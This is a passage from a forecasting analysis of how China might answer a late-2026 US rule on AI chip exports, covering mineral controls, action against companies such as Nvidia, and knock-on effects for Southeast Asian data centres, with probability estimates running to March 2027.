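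| Rented AI computing for Chinese companies | Mostly in Southeast Asia | None, because unused computing time can't be stored | 90 days' grace, then other providers or Chinese chips |

China's suspended mineral ban is a poor match for the needs of AI hardware. AI processors are made of silicon, and gallium goes mainly into related parts, such as power-supply chips and the lasers that link servers. Chipmaking depends more directly on yttrium, which China restricts separately through its April 2025 licences. A forecaster who watches only whether the suspension lapses could therefore miss a slowdown in yttrium licences, which would be much more dangerous and would need no public announcement.

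So far, chipmakers have coped with the yttrium shortage because they could pay very high prices and suppliers put them first. AI chip production is now valuable enough that it would probably remain among suppliers' top priorities. This protection would weaken if China withheld supplies from Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands at the same time, since there would be fewer foreign stocks to buy.

Action against companies has been more common during the truce and has precedents in earlier chip disputes. In May 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In December 2024, a week after Washington's third round of chip controls, China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

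A Chinese ban on buying Nvidia's chips would reduce the company's revenue but would not cause a shortage of AI hardware elsewhere, because other customers could buy the chips that China refused. Much of the harm would fall on China, since about 65% of the computing power in the Institute for Progress forecast for 2027 comes from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. However, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* suggests that a purchase ban would eventually affect only a small part of sales. The two percentages measure different things, since the first includes chips abroad and chips bought years ago, while the second concerns the market inside China. Together they suggest that a purchase ban will do less harm to both China and Nvidia over time.

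Antitrust cases are more flexible. A regulator can open an investigation, delay a merger or offer a settlement without depriving Chinese companies of chips, so these cases suit a government that wants to respond to the chip rule but keep the truce.

The damage to third countries has already begun. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. It adds that banks have put loans for related projects on hold, and estimates the affected trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

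The American rule has second-order effects. A Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers can lose its supply of servers because its suppliers would rather stop all shipments than risk a violation. American suppliers were similarly cautious after Washington's earlier company listings. An analyst who counted only Chinese retaliation would miss these effects and find no fallout so far.

The United States has threatened governments that don't help enforce the rule, and China could add to the pressure by restricting trade with those that do. Singapore was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may see data centres as targets when they want to harm their rivals. But China has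 an interest in keeping Southeast Asian data centres open to its companies, so it is more likely to bargain with the host countries than to punish them severely.

The list of routes is probably incomplete. Before the Nexperia dispute, few people would have predicted that a shortage of diodes costing a few cents each could stop a car factory. An AI server also contains thousands of cheap components, and no public source shows which of them have a single approved supplier in China.

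### An illustrative forecast to 31 March 2027

The following forecast illustrates the method. It runs from 5 December 2026 to 31 March 2027, which includes the known deadlines in January and February. The probabilities combine a small record with judgement, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones.

**1. Will China retaliate, and by when?** After a large US measure, the record gives about a 50% chance of a new Chinese mineral control within a month. Nineteen days have passed without one, and all five earlier controls came within ten days. Suppose that 90% of the controls that arrive within a month arrive in the first 19 days. The chance of one by 16 December is then

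(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If no retaliation arrives, adding this rule to the nine earlier US measures lowers the base rate from five in nine to five in ten. That offers little reassurance, because the coming deadlines give China reasons to act later.

**2. Which measure will it choose?** In the table, each possible future counts once, under its most severe new measure. A future with both an antitrust case and a broad ban therefore goes in the last row. A measure counts regardless of the reason China gives for it, because China's motives are often unclear.

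| Outcome by 31 March 2027 | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure, and the suspensions continue | 40% | 25–55% |
| Action against US technology companies or their products | 40% | 25–50% |
| The suspended mineral ban on the US returns | 12% | 5–25% |
| A broad ban or new controls affecting several countries | 8% | 3–15% |

The estimate for action against companies starts from the truce itself. China took such action in at least two of its first 13 months, June and August 2026. At that rate, the chance of at least one further case in about four months is

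1 − (11 ÷ 13)⁴ ≈ 49%.

The estimate is 40% because some of those cases would also involve a more severe measure and so belong further down the table.

There is hardly any record to use in estimating the risk that China will let a suspension lapse. It extended the suspensions of three sets of measures in November 2026, but these extensions were probably parts of one decision. If China keeps extending the mineral suspension by two months at a time, it will face two decisions before the end of March. If the risk of a lapse is 6% at each decision, the total risk is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12%.

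The last row covers measures like those of April and October 2025, including a return of the suspended October rules. China issued two such packages in the 41 months from July 2023 to November 2026, which implies an 18% chance of another in four months. The estimate is lower, at 8%, because the truce has survived several disputes and both leaders want to keep meeting. It is well above zero because analysts underestimated the October package even though they expected China to retaliate.

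**3. How much supply will buyers lose?** In the first two rows, most buyers lose nothing. If the ban on the United States returned, buyers there might lose 0 to 20% of their gallium metal and 30 to 70% of their germanium metal over several months, judging by 2025. After a broad control, total rare earth shipments might fall by 35 to 70% at first, and shipments of a single material such as yttrium could fall by over 90%.

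**4. How far will the loss spread?** Higher prices and trouble for small suppliers are likely in the last two rows. A stoppage at an advanced chip factory is much less likely. For a broad control to stop one by the end of 2027, the restriction would have to outlast stocks, and the factory would have to lack a substitute. With chances of 30% and 15% for those steps, the result is

0.08 × 0.30 × 0.15 ≈ 0.4%.

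If the three chances were 15%, 50% and 40%, the combined risk would be 3%. Both figures leave out routes that nobody has identified, so the true risk may be higher.

**5. How long will it last?** A broad control would probably ease for most buyers within one to three months, as in 2025, though a shortage of one material could last more than a year. The first mineral ban on the United States lasted about 11 months, so if it returned, it could last from a few weeks to a year. Company bans do little damage to the wider economy and can stay in place longer.

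**6. Will it draw a further measure?** The chance of a new US restriction or tariff threat is perhaps 80 to 95% after a broad control, since Washington escalated after both packages in 2025. It might be 40 to 60% after a lapse and 20 to 40% after action against companies, though these last two ranges are mostly judgement.

### What would change the forecast

Several dated events should move these estimates:

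| Date | Observation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to a longer truce at the G20 meeting in Florida | Less chance of a lapse or a broad ban |
| By the end of 2026 | A US investigation into Chinese overcapacity leads to tariffs above the level agreed with China | More chance of both |
| 10 January 2027 | The US lets its affiliates rule return, or China lets the October 2025 rules return | The first sharply raises the chance of a broad control; the second is one |
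| 27 January 2027 | China extends the mineral suspension for a year | The chance of a lapse by March falls close to zero |
| 17 February 2027 | US officials refuse most licences and enforce the rule strictly | More chance of action against companies |

Of these, the return of the affiliates rule would matter most, because the original rule came just before China's most ambitious package in 2025. Its return would justify raising the combined chance of the last two outcomes from 20% to around 50%, the share of large US measures that have drawn mineral controls. According to The Straits Times, people familiar with the overcapacity investigation expect any new tariffs to stay within the levels agreed with China, so new tariffs currently look like a less likely trigger.

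American politics could also affect the fallout. Nanos and colleagues describe two more bills on chip and technology controls, RASA and MATCH. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely path lies between a deal and strict enforcement, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. In that case, the severe outcomes would be unlikely partly because the United States had avoided provoking them.

Some triggers will be unscheduled events. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a leading critic of chip controls, resigned shortly before the November rule and returned within about two weeks, after lobbying by Trump. Stanciuc reports that calls for tighter controls grew after the resignation. A forecaster in October could hardly have foreseen the resignation or the return, so forecast ranges should be wide and revised often.

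The forecast's largest gap is slow licensing, which would count as "no new measure" even if factories ran short of materials. Monthly Chinese export figures for each material would show the problem sooner than official notices. A forecaster could set a threshold in advance, such as a fall of more than half in China's yttrium exports to Japan, Taiwan and the United States for two months in a row, and count that as retaliation regardless of how the ministry described it.
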